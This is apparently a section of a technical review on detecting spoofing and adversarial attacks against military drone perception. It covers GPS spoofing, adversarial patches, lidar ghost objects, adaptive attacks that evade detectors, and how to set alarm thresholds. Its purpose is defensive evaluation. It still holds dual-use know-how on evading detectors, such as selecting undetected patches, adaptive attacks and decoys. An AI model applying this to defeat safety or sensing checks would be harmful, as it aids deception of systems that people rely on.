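Later work suggests CUSUM's performance varies considerably. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) gives it scores between 0.58 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect, across several attacks and noise levels. The researchers compared it with their own learned method, which did better on most measures, so an independent test might find a smaller gap.

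*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) adds small, deliberate changes to a drone's control commands to expose false sensor readings. The method uses trusted sensors to calculate the range of readings that the suspect sensors could give after each change if they were not under attack. It chooses changes that separate this range from the range expected under an attack. If the two ranges do not overlap, detection is certain within the model's assumptions, which include a known limit on sensor noise. The paper tests the method in simulations of a drone under satellite-navigation and lidar attacks. The method still needs some sensors that the enemy has not compromised.

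*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a way to keep a drone safe when its sensors may be wrong. The filter compares past measurements to work out which positions and speeds are still plausible, then makes the smallest change to the planned command that keeps the flight safe. The researchers also tested it on a real drone. Like a degraded mode, it lets the drone keep flying before anyone knows which sensor is wrong.

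### Spoofed satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is the oldest operational case of this problem. A receiver calculates its position from the timing of weak radio signals, so a transmitter that imitates those signals can make it report a false position, which is called spoofing. Quinonez and colleagues cite spoofing incidents that affected more than 24 ships in the Black Sea. Experts believe these incidents were side effects of defences against drones. Quinonez and colleagues also note an unresolved debate over whether a foreign state used spoofing to capture a US military drone.

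Spoofing matters for perception because a surveillance drone calculates an object's coordinates from its own. The object detector can correctly label a truck while the system places it 300 metres from its true position, perhaps on top of a house. Checking the image alone would not reveal this error.

The usual defence is an innovation test, which compares the satellite position with a prediction from accelerometers and gyroscopes, which do not use radio signals. But small errors in these sensors add up over time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared causes a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. The test has to tolerate this drift, so a slow spoofing attack can stay within that tolerance and go undetected.

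An outside reference can reduce the drift. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes research that uses a single 5G base station to support the innovation test and recover the true position. It also describes a method that uses antenna arrays to measure the direction a signal comes from. False signals from a single ground transmitter all come from one direction, rather than from across the sky as real satellite signals do.

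Drones can also compare positions with each other, but this fails if spoofing shifts all their reported positions in the same way. If two drones 100 metres apart both report positions 50 metres too far north, the distance between them still looks right. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls such deception a structural blind spot and turns to absolute anchors, which are references outside the swarm.

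GuardAI, an EU-funded project on protecting AI in vehicles and drones, is developing a way to refine a drone's position by matching its camera view to satellite images. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) presents the method as part of an initial toolkit that still needs validation in more realistic conditions. Snow or fresh bomb damage would probably make the match less reliable. Combining several sensor types makes deception harder but does not rule it out. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) misled a car's combined position estimate by spoofing satellite navigation alone.

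### Agreement between frames

The simplest checks on a video use fixed rules. *PerceMon* (2021) tests two such rules in a driving simulator. A confidently detected object away from the edge of the image must also appear in the previous frame, and its bounding boxes in the two frames must overlap by more than 30%. These rules can catch a vehicle that appears suddenly, but they also flag ordinary mistakes, because object detectors often lose an object for a frame and find it again.

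On a drone, the overlap rule depends on how steady the camera is. A car 30 pixels long passes if its box moves 15 pixels along its length between frames, but fails if it moves 24. A slight turn of the camera could shift the whole image 24 pixels, so the system has to correct for the drone's motion before applying the rule.

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) compares the same model's outputs for the real frame and a predicted version of it. The method builds the predicted frame from earlier frames and an estimate of how each part of the image is moving. A large difference between the two outputs raises an alarm. In tests that included object detection and image segmentation, the method detected more than 95% of manipulated frames and took 0.03 to 0.4 seconds.

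Those tests covered only faint changes to the pixels. Xiao and colleagues limited the strength of the changes because people could easily see larger ones. An adversarial patch printed on a truck has no such limit, and it moves with the truck. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) point out in *That Person Moves Like A Car* that a patch can therefore keep the motion in the video consistent while still misleading the model. Agreement between frames shows only that the pattern was also present earlier, as a pattern painted on a roof would be.

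*AD$^2$* (2026), a more recent method for self-driving cars, trains a classifier to identify disagreement among three overlapping cameras and between two successive moments. It seems best suited to detecting interference with one camera or its data. A surveillance drone with a single camera could use only the comparison over time, unless another drone filmed the same road.

### Whether an object moves like its label

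PercepGuard, a system by Man and colleagues, checks an object detector's label against the object's motion. It feeds the position, height and width of the object's box in each frame, as a sequence, to a small neural network, which predicts the object's class from these numbers alone. If the detector labels the object "person" but the boxes move and change shape like those of a car, the system raises an alarm.

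They trained and tested it on real driving videos with five classes of object: bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. On ordinary videos, 5% of objects raised a false alarm. Five frames were enough for a decision, which the researchers equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But they describe the test videos as having five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. At 30 frames a second, five frames would show much less motion.

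The attacks used patches computed to make the object detector label a car as a person. Some were adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of PercepGuard to fool it as well. The table shows the results with the largest patches, except in the row where the attacker could alter most of the scene. The speed data are the car's own speed and its speed relative to the other object.

| Attacker's knowledge and reach | Data PercepGuard uses | Test videos | Detection rate |
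|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the defence | Boxes | Real | 100% |
| Knows the defence | Boxes | Real | 86% |
| Knows the defence and alters most of the scene | Boxes | Real | 42% |
| Knows the defence | Boxes and speeds | Simulated | 99% |
| Knows the defence and falsifies the car's own speed | Boxes and speeds | Simulated | 85% |
| Knows the defence and falsifies both speeds | Boxes and speeds | Simulated | 73% |

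Knowing the car's own speed helps because bounding boxes alone do not show an object's actual speed. Two cars driving in the same direction at 50 kilometres an hour barely move relative to each other, and the same is true of a stationary car and a person standing in front of it. If the speed data show that the car is moving fast, PercepGuard can rule out the person. The benefit disappears if the attacker also falsifies the speed data.

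The researchers also drove behind a vehicle while a screen or projector displayed misleading pictures and patches on its back. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 successful attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at about 2 miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

Tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 attack sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard. F1 combines the detection rate with precision and has a maximum of 1. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) kept the labels correct but shifted boxes slightly so that a self-driving car would predict the wrong path. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 such scenes. PercepGuard was built to find wrong labels, so this result mainly shows that its alarm should not be treated as a general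 test for manipulation.

*FlyTrap* (2025) tested PercepGuard on systems that follow a target by camera. PercepGuard's false alarm rate was lower than in the original study, probably because each video focused on a single object instead of a busy street.

PercepGuard's successors use more detail. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an object's parts fit its label. It reports that adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of reasoning to detect wrong labels.

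Checking motion is most useful when the confused classes move differently, such as a person and a vehicle, or a bird and a drone. None of the results above shows that motion can separate a tank from a military truck. Both can drive in the same convoy at the same speed, and when parked, neither has any motion to check.

### Size, shadows and blocked light

A size check needs the distance to the object. For a camera looking straight down, the object's length is

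L = n × D / f,

where n is its length in pixels, D is the distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At 600 metres with a focal length of 4,000 pixels, each pixel covers 15 centimetres, so an object 30 pixels long measures 4.5 metres. The hull of a modern battle tank is usually about 7 metres long, so the label "tank" is probably wrong. A 10% error in the distance causes a 10% error in the length, which would not change that conclusion but could confuse two types of truck.

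Shadows reveal whether an object has height. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and a solid object leaves an empty area behind it that the pulses cannot reach. On flat ground, the length of this shadow is

l = d × h / (H − h),

where d is the horizontal distance to the object's far side, h is its height and H is the height of the sensor. For a sensor 60 metres up and a vehicle 2.4 metres high whose far side is 100 metres away, the shadow should be about 4.2 metres long. A flat picture of the vehicle on the ground would have none.

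*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) uses this principle to expose ghost objects, which an attacker creates by sending false laser returns to a car's lidar. The researchers first examined 120 real street scenes and found shadows behind 597 of 607 objects. Their system calculates where each detected object's shadow should be and checks for laser points inside it. It identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

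Hau and colleagues put the method's effective range at 10 metres because an attacker could fake shadows farther away. Each false point replaces the real point behind it, so a ghost also creates some empty space. At 5 to 10 metres from the lidar they studied, a 2-by-2-metre patch of ground returns about 860 points, far more than the 200 an attacker was assumed to control. At 15 to 20 metres it returns about 200, few enough for the attacker to produce a convincing shadow.

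*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a related system, CARLO, which checks whether laser pulses pass through an object that should block them. A quick test measures what share of the points in the object's direction lie behind its bounding box. A high share suggests a ghost, because a real car would stop most of the pulses. If the result is unclear, CARLO divides the box into small cells and calculates how many of them the pulses crossed. The quick test takes about 5 milliseconds and the slower one about 100, but few cases need both, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

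The researchers inserted ghost cars 5 to 8 metres ahead in real street recordings and tested three object detectors. CARLO cut the attacks' success rate from more than 95% to below 9.5%. At least 99.5% of its alarms were correct, and the false alarms were all for real vehicles at least 40 metres away. Vehicles at that distance don't affect a car's immediate driving, but 40 metres is very close range for most military sensors.

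*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reproduced CARLO and Shadow-Catcher. CARLO stopped simple attacks only when the ghost object was close in front of the car. Shadow-Catcher performed worse than in its original tests because noisy points made shadows hard to estimate.

Both systems check only objects that the detector has reported. *You Can't See Me* (2022) shows that CARLO does not stop attacks that remove real obstacles from lidar data. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) first search the lidar data for shadows, which appear as empty areas, and then locate the objects casting them. This can find an object that the detector missed if its shadow is still in the data. Radar images taken at an angle also show dark areas behind tall objects, so a similar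 search might find a vehicle that the detector missed, but these lidar results do not show how well it would work.

### Whether the scene makes sense

Scene context can expose a label that would be plausible elsewhere, such as a ship on a mountain road. Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with SCEME, an earlier system that checks each object against its surroundings and the other objects in the same frame. SCEME's performance varied with the number of objects in view. It also ignored movement, so it could not distinguish a person crossing in front of a stationary car from a vehicle ahead that the detector had mislabelled as a person. When the researchers fed SCEME's scene descriptions over five frames into a PercepGuard-style network, the network detected 98% of 200 attacked sequences with a 3% false alarm rate.

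Learned context is less reliable in war. Air forces sometimes operate fighter jets from public roads, and armies hide vehicles in barns. A model that has learned where jets and vehicles normally belong may flag them as suspicious even when they are real and important. An alarm based on context should therefore lead to another look or a referral to the operator, without deleting the object from the record.

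GuardAI also studies a check that compares the object detector's boxes with the output of a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of the same image. If the detector reports a truck where the segmentation model finds only road, at least one of them is wrong. The check needs no second camera and could catch an attack aimed at the detector alone. It would fail if an attack misled both models in the same way, which is a realistic risk if they share part of their network.

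### Why a good decoy passes

These methods are best at exposing things that are not there or that do not match their label. A full-size dummy tank is a solid object of the right length that casts a shadow and blocks laser pulses. It appears in every frame and from every angle. While it stands still, its innovations stay close to zero, as a parked tank's would. None of the experiments above tested dummy vehicles, but this result follows from how the checks work. A cheap drone that imitates a more expensive one may also pass the motion test, because it flies.

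Longer observation can help identify decoys. A tank that has not moved for several days, has left no tracks and has no crew nearby is more likely to be a dummy. But a broken-down tank can look the same, and an enemy can tow a dummy to a new place at night. Checking for these signs makes a convincing decoy harder to produce but does not rule one out.

Passing the checks should therefore not raise the system's confidence that an object is a real target. For a dummy tank, a correct report would be "solid object, about 7 metres long, stationary", and someone would still have to identify it.

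## Testing detectors against an attacker who knows them

Developers measure an anomaly detector's detection rate on a particular collection of suspicious inputs. For snow or a worn sensor, a well-chosen collection gives a fair forecast of performance in the field, because neither changes in response to the detector. But an enemy who wants to stay hidden can study the detector and then choose an input that it misses.

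Suppose an anomaly detector catches 95 of 100 known adversarial patches. An enemy who has recovered the software from a crashed drone can try all 100 and print only the five that raise no alarm. The developers measured a detection rate of 95%, but the rate against this enemy may be close to zero. A more capable enemy can mount an adaptive attack, computing a new pattern that hides the vehicle and keeps the alarm score low. PercepGuard, the motion check described in the previous section, missed more attacks once the attackers knew about it.

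Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) showed that ten published detection methods failed once attackers designed attacks with them in mind. A later mathematical result gives a reason to expect such failures.

### How a robust alarm implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting a manipulated image is closely linked to classifying it correctly. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier, since a detector does not have to identify the object.

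He treats a classifier and its anomaly detector as one system, F, which returns either a label or a rejection. The distance between two images is a measure of how much they differ, such as the largest change in any pixel's brightness. F is robust on an image x up to a distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, returns either the correct label or a rejection. Requiring a correct label for x itself rules out a system that is safe only because it rejects everything.

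Tramèr uses F to build an ordinary classifier, G, which always gives a label. When F accepts an image, G returns F's label. When F rejects an image, G searches within ε/2 of it for an image that F accepts and returns F's label for that image. If no such image exists, G guesses.

Suppose F is robust on x up to ε, and an attacker changes x into x′, which lies within ε/2 of x. Then G provably labels x′ correctly.

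1. If F accepts x′, the label is correct, because x′ lies within ε of x.
2. If F rejects x′, the search will find at least one accepted image, because x lies within ε/2 of x′ and F accepts x.
3. The search may return a different accepted image, x″. Its distance from the original is

d(x, x″) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, x″) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so F's label for x″ is also correct.

G is therefore robust up to ε/2 on every image where F is robust up to ε. If F fails on 10% of images, G fails on at most 10%.

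Suppose F is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. An enemy changes a picture of a tank by 4 levels, and F rejects it. G then searches for an accepted picture within 4 levels of the altered one. Any picture it finds is at most 8 levels from the original, so F must have labelled it "tank".

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender writes each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors in a message but correct only one.

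Tramèr also proves a converse. Engineers could in principle use a classifier robust up to ε/2 to build a system robust up to ε. The system would reject any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it.

### Why a strong detection claim deserves doubt

G needs no more training data than F, only more computing time for each answer. Tramèr knows of no way to make classifiers more robust through computing time alone, and he cites evidence that they are limited by a lack of data. A claim that F is robust up to ε should therefore be as surprising as a claim that an ordinary classifier is robust up to ε/2. Researchers have tested ordinary classifiers more thoroughly, so the results of those tests are a useful check on claims about F.

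Tramèr applied this check to 14 published defences. Where a paper gave error rates at a fixed alarm threshold, he used the bound

share of failures ≤ false alarm rate + miss rate + error rate on unaltered images.

Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector, for example, had a false alarm rate of up to 20% on small colour photographs, missed up to 19% of attacks and mislabelled 5% of unaltered images. These errors add up to at most 44%, so the detector should have handled at least 56% of images safely. Tramèr's proof implies that there would then be a classifier that is right on 56% of images when the changes are half as large, but the best classifier he knew of managed 10%.

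Raghuram and colleagues did use adaptive attacks, but Tramèr concludes that the attacks were probably too weak. In a related test on handwritten digits, the attacker could make changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so a strong attacker could have turned many digits into others, which no detector could reliably notice.

Twelve of the 14 defences implied a classifier far better than the best of the time. The developers might have made a breakthrough without noticing, so this does not prove that any of the claims was false. It is more likely that most of them had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as evidence about all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of these defences. Tramèr's argument would not undermine a narrower claim, such as "this alarm catches these five known patches", but such a claim would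 give a military buyer much less information.

One limit of the proof is that G's search may be infeasible. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can change by up to 4 levels either way, there are about 10²⁹³¹ possible images. The case for doubt therefore depends on the view that extra computing time does not improve robustness, which is plausible but unproven. The proof also concerns the worst input that exists, whether or not an attacker could find it, so it does not show how well an alarm works against an enemy with little knowledge or access.

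The proof does not cover adversarial patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and this measure does not obey the distance rule in the proof. For instance, two small patches in opposite corners of an image do not add up to one patch of twice the size. The evidence on patches therefore has to come from experiments.

### How patch defences fared against adaptive attacks

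Zheng and colleagues included adaptive attacks in their comparison of patch defences, where the attacker knew each defence fully and designed patches to defeat both the defence and the object detector. These attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, though some defences held up much better than others.

Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC. Among the methods that learn to locate patches, only PAD was largely unaffected, so NAPGuard, one of the three best defences against ordinary patches, also became less effective. NutNet had the best average result against ordinary patches and DIFFender the worst, but NutNet was more susceptible than DIFFender to adaptive attacks. A buyer who chose a defence by its results against ordinary patches could therefore pick one that an enemy who knows how it works can defeat.

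Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model and DIFFender's to the randomness in its image generator. Both make it hard for an attacker to calculate how to improve a patch. But the two defences may have resisted only because these attacks were too weak. As Tramèr notes, defences that use randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate, and a more skilled attacker might succeed. PAD is also too slow for live video.

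Adaptive attacks gained little against Zmask and Jedi. Zmask detects unusually large feature values inside the object detector, and Jedi detects random-looking detail in the image. An attacker who suppresses these traits also weakens the patch. LGS was easier to bypass because it detects sharp changes in brightness, which an attacker can avoid with a smoother pattern. However, Zmask and Jedi were already among the weaker defences against non-adaptive attacks, so resistance to adaptive attacks does not by itself make a defence good.

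The two defences with mathematical guarantees also resist adaptive attacks, as long as the enemy's patches stay within the assumed limits. One of them, ObjectSeeker, tries every possible patch location, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. An enemy could exceed the limit by printing more patches.

All these tests used photographs of people. Zheng and colleagues tested printed patches and adaptive attacks in separate experiments, so their results do not show whether an adaptive patch still works after printing.

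### What a sound test includes

Testers should state what they assume the attacker knows. An attacker might have the complete software, know only its general design, be able to submit images and see the results, or know nothing about the system. A force needs results for several levels of knowledge, because secrecy may protect a new system only until the enemy captures one. Tests against an attacker with full knowledge come closest to a worst case.

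The attack should target the object detector and the anomaly detector together. Suppose an old patch hides 80 of 100 vehicles from the object detector, but the anomaly detector flags 72 of those 80 cases, so the patch gets past both detectors 8 times. An adaptive patch, designed to fool both, might hide only 40 vehicles but trigger only 10 alarms. It would then succeed 30 times, almost four times as often as the old patch. Testers who reported only the anomaly detector's 90% detection rate on the old patch would miss this.

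Testers have to fix the false alarm rate before they see the attacks. Otherwise they can lower the threshold until the detector flags everything, like the radar alarm described earlier, which flagged nearly every vehicle, known or unknown. Even a false alarm rate of 20%, as in the case Tramèr examined, would produce about 4,000 false alarms a day in the hypothetical fleet of twenty drones.

Testing with digital images also cannot fully replace testing with printed patterns on vehicles. In the physical trial by Zheng and colleagues, brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. At the nearly head-on angles where the defences did worst, average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. An average over all conditions would hide these differences, which an enemy can exploit by moving at dusk, for example. Testers should therefore report results separately for each distance,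 angle and light level.

Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it requires many trials. If 30 attacks at dusk all fail, the true success rate could still be 10%, since that rate would produce 30 failures in a row about 4% of the time. Testers should also record how long the attackers tried, because a failed attack may only mean that they stopped early.

### What the Pentagon asks testers to do

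The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves detailed test procedures to manuals such as *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational tests, which show how well a system works in realistic use, and live fire tests, which examine how well it survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the usual way to train an object detector, and does not apply to generative AI.

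Live fire tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Evasion means deceiving a system into producing wrong results, as an adversarial patch does. Interrogation means querying the system for information, which could help an enemy prepare an adaptive attack. Testers must also consider weaknesses in the data, the model and the sensors.

The manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see. This set must include out-of-distribution inputs and allow for erroneous ones. Withholding it prevents developers from tuning the system to the test, but a fixed set cannot adapt to a defence as an enemy can. Testers must also support the monitoring of fielded systems, including automatic alerts and ways to return to safer modes, and assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. But the manual does not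 specify how much simulated attackers should know about the detector, or require testers to fix a false alarm rate before the attacks begin. A programme could therefore run an evasion test with old adversarial patches and still appear to comply.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice for earlier stages of development. It recommends testing repeatedly with varied attacks, changing them as testers learn about the system, and checking each layer of defence. After the system is fielded, it recommends that a red team (people who play the enemy) keep looking for weaknesses. The guidebook warns that assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats. It acknowledges that few proven techniques exist for testing whether a system can diagnose and reduce such vulnerabilities itself.

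This advice is closer to adaptive evaluation than the binding manual is, but it applies only to systems that act physically. It excludes decision aids for humans, which seems to leave out software such as Maven that only suggests targets.

### SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has a programme to test such attacks in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme aims to build a model red team that can assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft likely to enter service within one to three years. DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the operational risks remain largely unknown. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data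 and could examine the model.

Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, describes its design in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. SABER has two nine-month exercises, with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle in one exercise and to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike mission in the other. The team can combine physical changes, attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare.

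The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. If the weights are equal and an attack cuts the vehicle's speed from 10 to 4 metres a second, P is 0.4. With T at 0.5 and C at 0.6, R is 2. If a defence forces the red team to spend more time to achieve the same effect, raising T to 0.8, R falls to about 1.67. The score can therefore reflect the extra time an attack takes, which a detection rate leaves out.

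DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes planned experiments at four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system (white-box) through gray-box and black-box to apparently none (hidden-box). The experiments will also examine how stealthy the attacks are, and the score will reflect how much they degrade a human supervisor's decisions. Both are relevant to a detector that refers cases to an operator. SABER does not aim to develop defences, but the red team will share its findings with the teams that provide the vehicles.

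DARPA's programme page gives no results. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so it could not finish before May 2027. The work is classified as Secret and participants need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, so outsiders may never see the error rates, even if the exercises succeed.

### Does detection still raise the attacker's costs?

Supporters of anomaly detectors can reply that an alarm can be useful without stopping every informed attacker. In the invented example above, the adaptive patch beat the whole system 30 times in 100. Without the anomaly detector, the enemy could have used the old patch and succeeded 80 times in 100.

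Tramèr's proof partly supports this reply. Letting a system reject images can, at least in principle, double the size of the change it withstands. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit that pattern. On small colour photographs, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4 brightness levels, while a system that could also reject images reached 37% against changes of up to 8 levels. An attacker would have to make larger changes to beat the second system, but neither guarantee covers most images.

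For patches, the best evidence comes from Zmask and Jedi, where evading detection weakened the attack. The natural-looking dog pictures described earlier involved a similar trade-off between evading the defence and hiding people. The results for SAC and LGS show that an attacker can also give up little by evading the defence.

None of these experiments measures how much money or time an enemy would spend, or how many vehicles it would lose, to defeat the detector. The enemy may also need to do this only once. Zheng and colleagues studied patches that work across many images, and an army that finds such a pattern for its trucks can print it on all of them. The defender can make the enemy repeat the work by replacing the anomaly detector, but then has to repeat the adaptive tests on the new one.

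## Setting the alarm threshold when attacks are rare

An anomaly detector can work against an informed attacker and still be of little use if nearly all its alarms are false. The hypothetical fleet of twenty drones reports 19,990 ordinary inputs a day and ten manipulated ones, so even a small error rate on the ordinary inputs produces more false alarms than true ones.

### From detection rate to precision

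Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real. With a base rate p, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f,

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

The numerator is the share of all inputs that are manipulated and raise an alarm. The denominator is the share of all inputs that raise an alarm for any reason.

Suppose the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 1%. The detector flags nine of the ten manipulated inputs and about 200 of the ordinary ones, so its precision is 9/209, or 4.3%. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of manipulation from 0.05% to 4.3%, but about 22 of every 23 alarms are false.

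A better detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all ten manipulated inputs, precision would rise only to 4.8%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall to

f = p × d / (1 − p) = 0.0005 × 0.9 / 0.9995 ≈ 0.045%,

which means nine false alarms a day. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%, although in practice a stricter threshold also lowers it.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
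|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 200 | 9 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 9 | 31% |
| 0.045% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 9 | 82% |

Published detectors seldom have false alarm rates near 0.045%. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested a patch detector on two models that control robots. The detector caught 97.8% and 93.8% of attacked images on average, with false alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. These results are good for the field, but even the lower false alarm rate is 20 times too high for this fleet.

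Confirming such a low rate also takes a lot of data. A team that tests 1,000 ordinary images and gets no false alarms has learned only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.045%, the team would need to test about 6,700 independent ordinary images with no false alarms.

### What "95% true positive rate" usually means

Papers on unfamiliar inputs often report a "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", or FPR95. This usually means the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when engineers set its threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it this way, and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had already used it in this sense. Because the "positives" are the ordinary inputs, the "false positives" are the unfamiliar inputs that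 the detector misses. A buyer could easily mistake FPR95 for the false alarm rate of a detector that catches 95% of attacks.

Every such score is measured at a threshold that engineers set to give a 5% false alarm rate. In the fleet, that rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day. A detector with an FPR95 of 10% would catch nine of the day's ten manipulated inputs, but only 0.9% of its alarms would be real. Lowering its FPR95 to zero would add one real alarm a day without reducing the number of false alarms.

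Some researchers use the opposite convention. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and counts the clean inputs that raise an alarm. With that definition, an FPR95 of 10% would mean 2,000 false alarms a day in the fleet. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers that cite one another switch between the two definitions without saying so. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) mixes the two, defining the measure as the share of unfamiliar inputs taken for familiar ones and then linking it to a model's tendency to raise false alarms. A buyer's safest course is to ask what share of ordinary inputs raised an alarm.

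### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Precision alone can't settle where the threshold should be, since a missed attack may cost far more than a false alarm. The likelihood ratio makes it possible to weigh the two. For an anomaly score s, it is

L(s) = P(s | manipulated) / P(s | ordinary).

If 4% of manipulated inputs and 0.2% of ordinary ones get a particular score, its likelihood ratio is 20.

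Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that an input is manipulated are p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by L(s). Staying silent is a mistake if the input is manipulated, at a cost of C_miss, and raising an alarm is a mistake if the input is ordinary, at a cost of C_false. An alarm therefore has the lower expected cost when

L(s) > (1 − p)/p × C_false/C_miss.

In the fleet, (1 − p)/p is 1,999. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is about 2, so the system should flag any input whose score is at least twice as likely for a manipulated input as for an ordinary one. An input exactly at that threshold has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being manipulated. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is about 20.

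To see how this affects the number of alarms, suppose a hypothetical detector's scores for ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for manipulated inputs follow the same curve centred on 3. The AUROC is then 0.98, which would look excellent in a paper. Costs in the table are measured in false alarms.

| Threshold on L | Detection rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Daily cost if a miss costs 100 |
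|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 9.0 | 834 | 1,860 | 940 |
| 20 | 69% | 6.9 | 125 | 3,200 | 430 |
| 640 | 26% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7,400 | 750 |

At the threshold in the last row, half the alarms are real, but the detector misses about seven of the ten attacks. With a miss cost of 1,000, this threshold has by far the highest total cost. Low precision can therefore be worth accepting to catch more attacks, although, as with Chow's rule, the cost of each false alarm rises as operators' queues grow.

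*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) uses the same factors to choose the operating point for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Its method combines the harm from mistakes with the "hostility" of the environment, meaning the prior probability of an intrusion, and covers a single detector or a pair.

Testers can estimate P(s | manipulated) only from attacks they already have, so many developers set the threshold from clean data alone, as Rainey and colleagues did for their radar images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this approach with a target false alarm rate such as 2%. The actual rate stays on target only while ordinary inputs stay the same. In *RESCUE* (2026), one type of robot monitor had a target false alarm rate of 5% but reached 26.5% in the main tests. A fleet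 with that rate would get about 5,300 false alarms a day.

### The base-rate argument in computer security

Network defenders faced this problem decades ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so the base rate is 0.002%. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of the alarms are real. If the detection rate falls to 70%, the figure is still 58%. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

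Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks, and he set a maximum false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. He compared this requirement with the results of three published evaluations. The false alarm rates of the anomaly-based systems were at least ten times too high. Some systems that look for the signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement, but in one large evaluation their detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new. Their false alarm rates did not rise, and Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. A military test that adds new patches to the same footage would have the same flaw.

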